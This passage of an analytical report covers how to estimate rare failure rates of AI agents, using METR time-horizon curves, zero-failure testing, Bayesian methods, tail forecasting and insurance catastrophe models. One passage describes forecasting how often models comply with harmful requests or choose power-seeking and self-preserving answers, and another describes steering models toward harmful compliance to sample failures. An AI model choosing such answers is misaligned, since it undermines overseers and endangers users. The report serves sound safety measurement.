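The Weibull curve is lopsided, falling more slowly than the log-logistic on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and more quickly on longer ones. On tasks 16 times as long as the horizon, the example's Weibull curve gives a success rate of 2.6% and its log-logistic curve gives 9%. Most of the suite's tasks are longer than a weak agent's horizon, so the fit depends heavily on them. If success on those tasks drops as quickly as the Weibull curve does, the analyst needs a steeper log-logistic curve to match it. But a log-logistic curve is symmetrical, so making it steeper on long tasks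 also raises its predicted success rate on short ones. Raising *b* from 0.832 to 1.13 would lift the example's log-logistic 99% horizon to about 10 minutes, 20 times the Weibull figure.

The gap can also shrink when the agent is strong, because few test tasks are longer than its horizon and the fit depends mostly on the shorter ones. If the analyst chose the log-logistic slope so that both curves agreed at 50% and at 90%, *b* would be 0.70 and the log-logistic 99% horizon would be 51 seconds, against 31 for the Weibull. The size of the disagreement depends on which tasks the testers used, so it has to be recalculated for each new agent rather than taken from Ord's factor of 20 or the example's 4.6.

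### METR's comparison of alternative curves

In March 2026, Barry compared METR's usual log-logistic fit with eleven alternatives, including the Weibull and ceiling models, several flexible curves with no fixed formula, and a log-logistic model in which all agents share one slope. Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at 12 hours. Across reasonable methods, its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The estimates varied less for most other AI models.

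Barry compared the curves' predictions by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and scoring its predictions for the missing family. Leaving out whole families matters because tasks in a family are so alike that results on one would reveal results on the others. The shared-slope model did best on both measures of error. The Weibull model, the ceiling model, METR's usual model and one of the flexible curves all did similarly well.

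This is the strongest evidence that the structural uncertainty is real and does not come from one analyst's choices. Barry concluded that reasonable choices mostly stay within METR's published confidence intervals and that the selection of tasks matters more. That is fair for 50% and 80% horizons, but it could falsely reassure readers about 99% horizons, where the spread can be much larger than the twofold spread at 80%. In an extreme case, the Cauchy curve, another of the alternatives, given the same slope as the others at 10 hours, would put the example agent's 80% horizon at 73 minutes but its 99% horizon at far less than a billionth of a second. Barry did not list it among the curves that predicted well, so the held-out test helps at least somewhat to rule out bad candidates.

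The comparison also showed that a few failures at easy tasks can greatly change the estimated horizons. The log-logistic model predicts a success rate extremely close to 100% on very short tasks, and the usual fitting method heavily penalises failures that the model rated as very unlikely. If an agent achieves 90% on tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. Applying METR's formula to these figures gives a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds for the real results and nearly 4 minutes for the altered ones.

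METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) explains that the reverse can also happen. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, and an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The problem is severe at 99%, because the agent's estimated failure rate on one-minute tasks may depend more on its results on ten-hour tasks than on its results on short ones. Kwa thinks nobody can fit 99% horizons with a benchmark of this size and quality, and METR does not publish them.

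The ceiling in a ceiling model may come from faulty tests rather than from the agent. If 2% of the easy tasks are broken or unfair, even a perfect agent will score 98% on them, and a flexible enough analysis will put its 99% horizon at zero.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, horizons double under every formula, and the ratio between the Weibull and log-logistic horizons stays the same. Random errors are more troublesome because they flatten the curve relating task length to success. When Barry corrected for them, four of the models put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, and this closer agreement is again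 at 80%.

### When length is a poor guide to difficulty

All four formulas distinguish tasks only by length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, added a separate difficulty for each task, so that two one-hour tasks could differ. This changed the estimates a lot even at 80% reliability, far below 99%. METR had put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 15 minutes. Moss estimated 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. The second estimate is lower because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones can raise it, since no task can have a success rate above 100%.

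A company deciding which tasks to leave unreviewed needs the figure for a random task, unless it can identify the hard ones beforehand. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method already comes close to giving that figure, because it fits one curve to all tasks of a given length, hard and easy. Moss conceded that METR's figure was not the one for a typical task. Barry had also built a model with separate task difficulties, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, not a tenth of them. Barry guessed that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The exchange did not settle the matter, but it showed that two competent analysts using similar methods and largely the same data can disagree by more than a factor of ten, even at 80%.

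Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether difficulty rises steadily with task length. In October 2026 they reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve whose shape was the same for all the AI models. This curve predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope log-logistic on all 12 of their measures, though many of the differences were small. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Under the example's log-logistic model, lowering the limit on task length from 30 minutes to 2 cuts the failure rate on the longest permitted tasks from 7.6% to 0.9%. But if difficulty is nearly flat over that range, the company would give up most of the agent's unreviewed work and gain very little safety.

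Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the rival curves nearly coincided on the charts. Nguyen and Fithian tested horizons at 50% and 80% success, so a better score on those tests is weak evidence about failure rates of 1 in 100 or lower. If AI models share one curve shape, a company deploying a new model will have an estimate of its rare failures that comes partly from how older models failed.

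METR has since been extending its tests toward longer tasks. In May 2026 it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new METR assessment published in November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The assessment includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR needs longer tasks to keep measuring 50% horizons as AI models improve, but they do little to help set an autonomy threshold, which depends on how often an agent fails at short tasks.

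### How to find the disagreement

An analyst who fits only one curve will not discover that the models disagree. The usual check, which METR also uses, is to resample the test results many times and refit the curve each time to produce a confidence interval. Every refit uses the same formula, so the interval covers parameter uncertainty but not structural uncertainty.

1. Before testing, list the formulas to fit. They should differ in how they treat easy tasks, so the log-logistic, Weibull and ceiling models make a reasonable minimum. A flexible curve is worth adding to catch flat stretches like the one between 2 and 30 minutes.
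2. Test the agent on the kind of work it will do. Kwa reports that time horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, so METR's published figures may be far off for, say, an agent that fills in web forms.
3. Read the record of every failure on an easy task and remove the ones that a broken test caused. A handful of these can move a 99% horizon several-fold.
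4. Fit every formula to the same results, with its own slope, and compare errors on families of tasks left out of the fitting. Drop any formula that clearly predicts worse.
5. For each formula that remains, calculate the horizon at the tolerable failure rate and at a rate ten times lower, along with the failure rate on the tasks the company actually wants to leave unreviewed.

Analysts often stop after the fourth step and report the best-scoring model. But held-out error is a poor test of how well a model predicts rare failures, because the common measures change very little when those predictions are wrong. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of short tasks and a model predicts 2.5%. The error raises the expected Brier score on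 those tasks only from 0.0099 to about 0.0101, although it makes a break-even decision appear to lose $7.50 a task. A slightly better fit to middling tasks can easily outweigh that increase. Two models with similar scores may therefore predict the tasks in the suite equally well but not be equally safe to act on.

The fifth step also shows where the disagreement between models affects the decision. Hamilton's results count against the constant-hazard model, which leaves the analyst in the example with three models. For tasks of up to 31 seconds, the failure rate is at or below 1% under all three, so the company can skip the reviews. For tasks longer than 2.4 minutes, it is above 1% under all three, so the company should keep the reviews. Between 31 seconds and 2.4 minutes, the decision depends on the model, and the test results do not determine which one to use.

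## Finding out whether more testing would settle it

For the example agent, the models that the fitting did not rule out give conflicting results for tasks lasting between 31 seconds and 2.4 minutes. The obvious next step is to give the agent many tasks of that length and count its failures. The count needs no assumption about how success falls with task length, so it can settle a question that METR's comparison of curves left open. Whether the company can afford the count depends mostly on how low the tolerable failure rate is.

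### Counting failures

Suppose the agent fails on each task with probability *p*, independently of the other tasks. Its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, a run without failures is good evidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, and statisticians call *p* a 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3 / *p*. So after *n* tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 / *n*, a result known as the rule of three.

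| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed, with no failures | Cost at $5 per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the example's limit) | 299 | $1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About $15,000 |
| 0.05% (the clinics' average of one harmed patient a year) | 5,990 | About $30,000 |
| 1 in 19,000 (the clinics' stricter limit) | About 57,000 | About $285,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About $15 billion |

The costs assume that a person checks every result, for the same $5 that a review costs in the example.

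A test that allows no failures often rejects good agents. An agent whose true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure. The company can reject fewer good agents by running a longer test that permits some failures. To rule out a 1% failure rate, it needs about 470 tasks if it permits one failure and about 630 if it permits two. The 0.5% agent passes the 630-task test 39% of the time. The company should fix the number of tasks beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good is likely to overstate the agent's reliability.

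### Telling two models apart

On one-minute tasks, the example agent fails 0.49% of the time under the log-logistic model and 1.48% under the Weibull. The number of tasks needed to tell these apart depends on how often the company is willing to be wrong. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the log-logistic model when that model is true (a false alarm), and wants a 90% chance of rejecting it when the Weibull is true (the test's power). The usual approximation is:

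*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + 1.282 × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.645 and 1.282 are the numbers of standard deviations that leave 5% and 10% of a bell curve in one tail. The square roots are 0.0696 and 0.1208, so the numerator is about 0.269. The gap between the rates is 0.00995. Dividing 0.269 by 0.00995 and squaring the result gives about 730 tasks.

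In 730 tasks, the company should expect between three and four failures if the log-logistic model is right and about 11 if the Weibull is. It could reject the log-logistic model at seven or more failures, which an exact calculation shows would give a false alarm rate of 7% and power of 91%. Raising the cut-off to eight reduces the false alarm rate to 3% and the power to 85%. Meeting both targets strictly takes about 790 tasks. Elsewhere in the disputed band, the approximation gives about 600 tasks at 2.4 minutes and about 890 at 31 seconds.

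The ceiling model is much harder to separate from the others because its failure rate on one-minute tasks, 0.98%, is about halfway between theirs. Telling it from the Weibull would take about 4,100 tasks. But failing to identify it would lose the company almost nothing, because skipping a review at that failure rate gains only 8 cents on average.

These calculations assume that every recorded failure is the agent's own. Suppose that 1% of the test tasks are broken and fail even perfect work. An agent that follows the log-logistic model will then fail 0.49% of the time through its own mistakes and about another 1% because of the broken tasks. The total is 1.48%, which is the rate the Weibull model predicts for a test with no broken tasks. The company would reject the right model and keep paying for reviews it did not need, and a larger test would only make it more confident in the wrong model.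 If it knew that exactly 1% of the tasks were broken, it could correct for them, but the number of tasks needed would rise to about 1,600. A lenient grader causes the opposite error: if it passed half of all failed work, an agent that follows the Weibull model would appear to fail on only 0.74% of tasks, which is under the limit.

The harm from near-duplicate tasks is harder to see. Suppose the 730 tasks consist of 73 families of ten variants each, and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation. The divisor here is 5.5, so 730 tasks provide about as much information as 133 independent ones. If the variants in each family always passed or failed together, the 730 tasks would provide only as much information as 73 independent ones.

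METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with label noise (wrongly scored results) far below 1%. By the rule of three, 300 tasks is about the fewest that could support a claim of 99% reliability, and only if the agent fails none of them. It is too few to tell the example's models apart reliably. With a cut-off of four failures, the company would detect the Weibull's higher failure rate only about 65% of the time. The tasks also need to be diverse because a narrow set may leave out the kind that the agent would fail in real use.

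### Where direct testing runs out

At a limit of 1%, a careful company can do all this in a few weeks. The limit in the last line of the table would take too long to test, a problem engineers in older fields have known about for decades. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight control program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program at that limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

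Butler and Finelli also found that extrapolation would not shorten the wait. A reliability growth model fits a curve to a program's falling failure rate as programmers find and remove bugs, then projects the curve forward. In one experiment, the failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after one bug fix to 0.08% after six. Even if that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

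Butler and Finelli allowed one exception: a system that receives only one input a day, but that testers can run in a tenth of a second per input, would need just 1.3 years of testing. AI agents are a little like this, because a company can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for real customers. But testers must also check whether each answer is right, which, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, often takes longer than producing it. For an agent, this checking is likely to be the main expense.

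Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior distribution (their beliefs before the test) and updates it with the results. They showed that an assessor with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. That assessor would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to believe that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours. Strong prior beliefs can support a claim that testing alone can't, but the claim then rests almost entirely on those beliefs. An assessor who wants to claim a median of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing essentially has to believe that figure before the test starts.

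Records of real software projects also show diminishing returns. Programmers tend to find the most frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They advised designing the software's surroundings so that nobody needs to depend on it being extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance followed this approach by forbidding designers to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. For an agent, this could mean keeping backups it cannot reach, which makes a failure less harmful and so raises the tolerable failure rate to a level that tests can verify.

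The best-known version of the argument, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), applies the same zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, using the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to do this. Showing with 80% power that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

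By their figures, testing for more common accidents takes less driving. To rule out a rate as high as the human one, cars must drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. The same fleet could drive either distance within two months. Similarly, a company can measure how often an agent botches a file conversion, but not how often it destroys a database if that happens only once in ten million tasks.

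In an email that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini says that Kalra and Paddock are right if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Assessors usually have other evidence, such as the record of earlier versions or an analysis of the design, but it is hard to give that evidence weight without slipping into wishful thinking.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

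An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a prior distribution over every possible failure rate. Few experts hold beliefs that detailed, and the details they invent to fill the gaps can determine the conclusion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, proposed a formal way to make cautious claims from an expert's judgement, which later work calls conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they believe, considers every prior that fits those beliefs, and reports the result under the least favourable one.

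Suppose the company is 90% confident, from its experience with similar agents, that the failure rate on its short tasks is at most 0.1%, and has no other beliefs about the rate. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. The least favourable prior assigns 90% probability to a rate of 0.1%, the worst value consistent with the company's belief, and the remaining 10% to a rate just above 1%, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. After *n* tasks without a failure, the odds that the agent is acceptable are 9 × (0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ to 1. The company needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes 83 tasks without a failure, instead of the 299 it would need with no prior belief. If it had been only 50% confident, it would need 326.

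The savings come entirely from the 90%, so the company has to be able to defend that figure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise says that this kind of analysis can reduce the test miles required for self-driving cars to a feasible level if engineers already have good reason for high confidence. It also warns that the tests must use the same version of the software. An update to the AI model behind an agent can therefore make earlier results much less useful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes attempts to count some of the evidence from one version towards the next, but these depend on assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement.

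Researchers have also tried to relax the assumption that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results depend on one another, and allows an assessor to doubt that they are independent. This suits agent tests well because many test tasks are similar.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the least favourable prior also changes with the question, and that using the wrong one always errs towards optimism. A break-even decision depends on the expected failure rate, whereas the calculation above concerned confidence in a bound. Suppose the company with the 90% belief has completed ten tasks without a failure. If it reuses the prior from that calculation, it gets an expected failure rate of 0.18%. The least favourable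 prior for the expected rate puts the doubtful 10% at a failure rate of around 9.5%, which raises the expected rate to 0.47%. An assessor may instead care most about the chance of a long run without any failure. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst case for that question.

The method cannot produce evidence of extreme reliability from a small test. It does keep the company from claiming more than its beliefs and test results support, and it shows how much of the claim depends on each.

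### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't show how close each pass came to failing. Two requests may both get a safe answer, even though the chance of a harmful answer was one in ten for the first and one in a billion for the second. The five-step forecasting method that Anthropic published in 2025 uses these probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

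1. Draw a random sample of queries like those the AI model will receive in use, perhaps 1,000 of them.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many responses to the query or, for a specific piece of text, calculate the probability from the model's own output probabilities.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the small probabilities.
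4. Take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of the queries scored at least as high as each one. Plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to one query in 100,000, or whatever the scale of use will be, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to study floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. For one of these, the Gumbel, the plot in step 4 becomes straight far enough into the tail.

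Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Making the queries ten times rarer shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent will shrink by another third with each further tenfold step. The elicitation probability will then be at least 0.2% for one query in 10,000, 1.7% for one in 100,000, and 6.5% for one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries in which nothing went wrong could therefore be used to forecast serious trouble over a million queries.

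Anthropic tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared these forecasts with the true values and with forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a lognormal curve to all the sampled requests without giving extra weight to the extremes.

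The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, compared with 2.4 orders for the lognormal curve. For the average to be that high, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average, so the method usually works well but can fail badly. Underestimates of risk are the dangerous errors, and the method made them only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal.

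The method did better at predicting how many queries would cross a given danger level. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 to 4 for the lognormal. In another experiment, the researchers varied the instructions that set up Claude as an assistant and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers may not reflect what an agent does with real tools.

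Anthropic acknowledges that ten scores are few to base a forecast on, and that the method assumes test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Anthropic also never tested extrapolations of more than three orders of magnitude, because it could not check forecasts against true values at larger scales.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two sources of the errors. First, the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but by chance that score is sometimes a much rarer event, and the fitted line then climbs too fast. With ten scores, this makes the forecast too high on average. Second, the true tail may curve away from a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low, depending on which way the tail bends.

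The third source matters most for safety. Users may send a rare kind of query that the test lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. The fitted line then describes only the common kinds of query, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum found this on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 language models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although it covered only about eight times as many prompts as the sample.

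A company cannot easily rule out this kind of error, because it can't test for missing queries it doesn't know about. A direct count can also miss rare kinds of task. If the example agent always fails on a kind that makes up one in 1,000 short tasks, a test of 730 tasks has a 48% chance of including none of that kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the AI model so that its riskiest queries fall closer to the line. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple navigation task. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training requires samples of the rare queries or similar ones. It also requires control over the model, so developers can use it but most companies that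 buy an agent can't.

The forecast is about the riskiest query, which matters when one failure would be a disaster. The example involves a break-even decision, which depends on the average failure rate. For an ordinary agent with a 1% limit, counting failures is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

### Producing rare failures on purpose

Another way to study failures too rare to wait for is to make them common and then correct for that. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five openly available AI models 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The most resistant of the five, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

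These figures depend heavily on the AI judge that marked the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of the requests appear to have produced harm, even if none had. The broad finding is still believable because the models differed greatly under the same judge, but the exact percentages are less certain.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with complying with harmful requests. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as one hundredth of an answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times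 fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have about a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a technique from physics to find unusually hard-to-read text from a very small model trained to write children's stories. Their program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favoured difficult text. They then corrected statistically for this bias. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generations produced examples of text that the model would write about once in a hundred trillion attempts. The researchers caution that some estimates for extremely rare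 text could still change substantially with more computing, though they are probably of the right order of magnitude.

Neither method is close to giving a failure rate for an agent at work, though both are impressive where they apply. Dorman and colleagues used a single opening sentence for their main results. Their program could also search step by step towards worse text because readability changes gradually. A database is either deleted or not, so testers would first need to measure how close the agent came to deleting it. Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's internals, which customers of the leading AI companies do not have. Schwarzer and Niekum add that causing many severe failures on purpose may itself be dangerous, a serious concern for an agent with real tools.

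This kind of sampling measures how often a model fails on a particular input, but it can't show which inputs are missing from the test. In METR's data, an agent that attempted the same task repeatedly usually passed every time or failed every time, so an agent's failure rate probably depends more on which tasks it receives than on luck within each task. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A company with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from new tasks, including reworded ones, than from thousands of attempts at the old ones.

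### Deciding whether another test is worth its cost

More data is worth collecting only if it could change what the company does. Outside the disputed band, the example's three models already lead to the same decision about whether to review, so extra tests there might improve the company's estimates but would be unlikely to change that decision.

Inside the band, the company can compare the cost of a test with the cost of a mistake. Suppose each new test task costs $25 to write and check, so 730 cost $18,250. On one-minute tasks, skipping a review gains $2.56 on average if the log-logistic model is right and loses $2.41 if the Weibull is. A wrong choice therefore costs the company at most $2.56 a task. If it expects to give the agent fewer than about 7,100 such tasks, the test costs more than the worst possible mistake, and the company should decide without it. This conclusion doesn't require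 assigning probabilities to the models.

With more tasks than that, whether the test is worth running depends on how likely each model is. Suppose the company gives the log-logistic and Weibull models an even chance. Without a test, it would skip the reviews and gain about 8 cents a task on average. With the test and the cut-off of seven failures, it would usually make the right choice, and its average gain would rise to about $1.09 a task. The test is therefore worth about $1.01 a task and would pay for itself after about 18,000 tasks. If the company were 90% sure of the log-logistic model at the start, the test would be worth only about 6 cents a task, because correcting mistakes would save about 22 cents a task on average and false alarms would cost about 16.

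The company should count only the tasks it expects to assign before the agent changes. If the supplier replaces the underlying AI model every three months, the company would have to assign about 200 tasks a day to reach 18,000 in that time. Testing costs much less if the company already reviews this kind of work, since it can record the results of those reviews instead of writing new tasks.

A company should also check whether the test it can afford would be good enough. If it cannot keep the share of broken tasks well below the failure rate it wants to measure, or cannot find enough different tasks, a larger sample will give it a precise estimate of something other than that rate. In that case, it should spend the money on cleaning up its existing tests first.

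The clinics face a harder choice, because supporting their limit of one failure in 19,000 messages would take about 57,000 checked messages without a failure, more than a quarter of a year's traffic. An agent that failed half as often as the limit allows would still have less than a one-in-four chance of passing. If the clinics cannot afford that much checking or cannot wait for it, they will have to decide while the models still give different estimates, and whoever decides will need to know how far apart those estimates are.

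## How catastrophe modellers report disagreement about extreme losses

Insurers have worked with conflicting models of rare disasters for more than thirty years. A company that insures houses in Florida has to estimate what it could lose in a hurricane worse than any it has ever paid for, and it usually buys that estimate from a specialist firm, called a vendor. Vendors study the same storms but produce very different estimates, much as the log-logistic and Weibull models give very different estimates for the example agent. Some of the industry's ways of reporting these differences would suit an autonomy threshold, but others hide them from the people who have to decide.

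### From storms to a loss curve

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation of disasters and the losses they cause. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, a paper written with help from scientists at a large insurer, divides the work into four stages:

1. Hazard: simulate the hurricanes and how often they strike.
2. Damage: estimate what the wind and water would do to buildings.
3. Exposure: work out which of the damaged property the insurer covers, and on what terms.
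4. Financial loss: calculate what the insurer would have to pay.

The historical record contains too few storms for the first stage. In 1986 Karen Clark, who later founded the modelling firm AIR, proposed a way to generate more. The official record then listed about 150 hurricanes that had struck the United States since 1900. Clark randomly recombined their features, such as central pressure, forward speed and direction, into tens of thousands of plausible storms.

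Suppose a modeller simulates 10,000 years of storms, adds up the insurer's losses in each year, and sorts the years from worst to best. The 100th-largest total is the one-in-100-year loss, and the 40th-largest is the one-in-250-year loss. Plotting each loss against the share of years that exceed it gives the exceedance probability curve. The insurer uses the average of all 10,000 totals to help set the premium, and the largest losses on the curve to help decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy.

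Simulating a million years instead of 10,000 would smooth the curve but would not correct errors in the simulated storms, because all of them come from the same century or so of real hurricanes and the modeller's assumptions about them.

### What Hurricane Andrew exposed

Insurers made little use of these models until August 1992, when Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida. Many had based their prices on losses from the previous two decades, which had been unusually quiet. Judging from Hurricane Hugo's record losses in 1989, they thought a Florida hurricane could cost the industry about $4 billion at most. Andrew cost roughly four times that. Before the storm arrived, AIR's model had put the potential damage at $13 billion. Eleven insurers in Florida went bankrupt and left about 16,000 homeowners with $465 million in unpaid claims, which the state had to cover.

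Those two decades could prove little, as the arithmetic behind the rule of three shows. If the years are independent, 20 years without a disaster rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 14%, or roughly one disaster every seven years. A hurricane with a 2% chance of striking each year has a 67% chance of being absent from a 20-year record. A company makes the same mistake when it stops reviewing its agent's work after a short run without failures.

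The insurers also could not have relied on a longer loss record, because the amount and value of the property they covered had changed since the earlier storms. A catastrophe model can estimate the losses those storms would cause to today's houses, provided the insurer knows what it covers. In some coastal counties in 2004 and 2005, the models missed 30% to 60% of the losses because insurers had entered poor data about the buildings.

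### How far apart the vendors are

After Hurricane Andrew, insurers, reinsurers and regulators began to negotiate from the same kind of loss curve, but the curves differed between vendors. In 2014, the three leading vendors' estimates of the insured loss from a one-in-250-year Florida hurricane ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion.

The highest estimate of the one-in-250-year hurricane loss is 2.8 times the lowest, which is $54 billion. The models may disagree even more about probability. Suppose that doubling a loss makes it a quarter as likely to be exceeded, a reasonable pattern for catastrophes. A loss of $54 billion or more would then happen about once in 32 years on the highest estimate, compared with once in 250 years on the lowest. An insurer that would be ruined by a $54 billion hurricane could therefore pass Europe's one-in-200-year solvency test with one vendor's model and fail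 it badly with another's.

An insurer that buys only one model does not see how much models disagree about extreme losses. The vendor supplies a single loss curve, and any uncertainty it reports around that curve comes from its own model.

### Thirteen models and one number

Vendors also face disagreement among their own models. RMS, a leading vendor now owned by Moody's, built its preferred forecast of hurricane landfalls, the medium-term rate, from 13 models. The set is proprietary, but *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* reconstructs its structure from RMS's publications.

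RMS started with two models. One predicted hurricane landfalls directly from past landfalls, and the other predicted how many storms would form in the Atlantic and then estimated what share would reach the coast. RMS added a version of each that took account of sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans, making four models. It then made two more variants of each of the four, for a total of 12. The thirteenth was the long-term rate, a statistical model that treats hurricane frequency as constant over time.

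The two sets of variants assume contradictory explanations for the scarcity of hurricanes in the 1970s and 1980s. The "shift" variants assume it was caused by a natural cycle in Atlantic temperatures, which could bring another quiet period. The "active baseline" variants assume that airborne particles, mainly from volcanoes, cooled the ocean. Under that explanation no cycle would bring the quiet back, so these variants forecast more landfalls. At least one of the explanations is wrong, and simulating more storms with either set will not show which.

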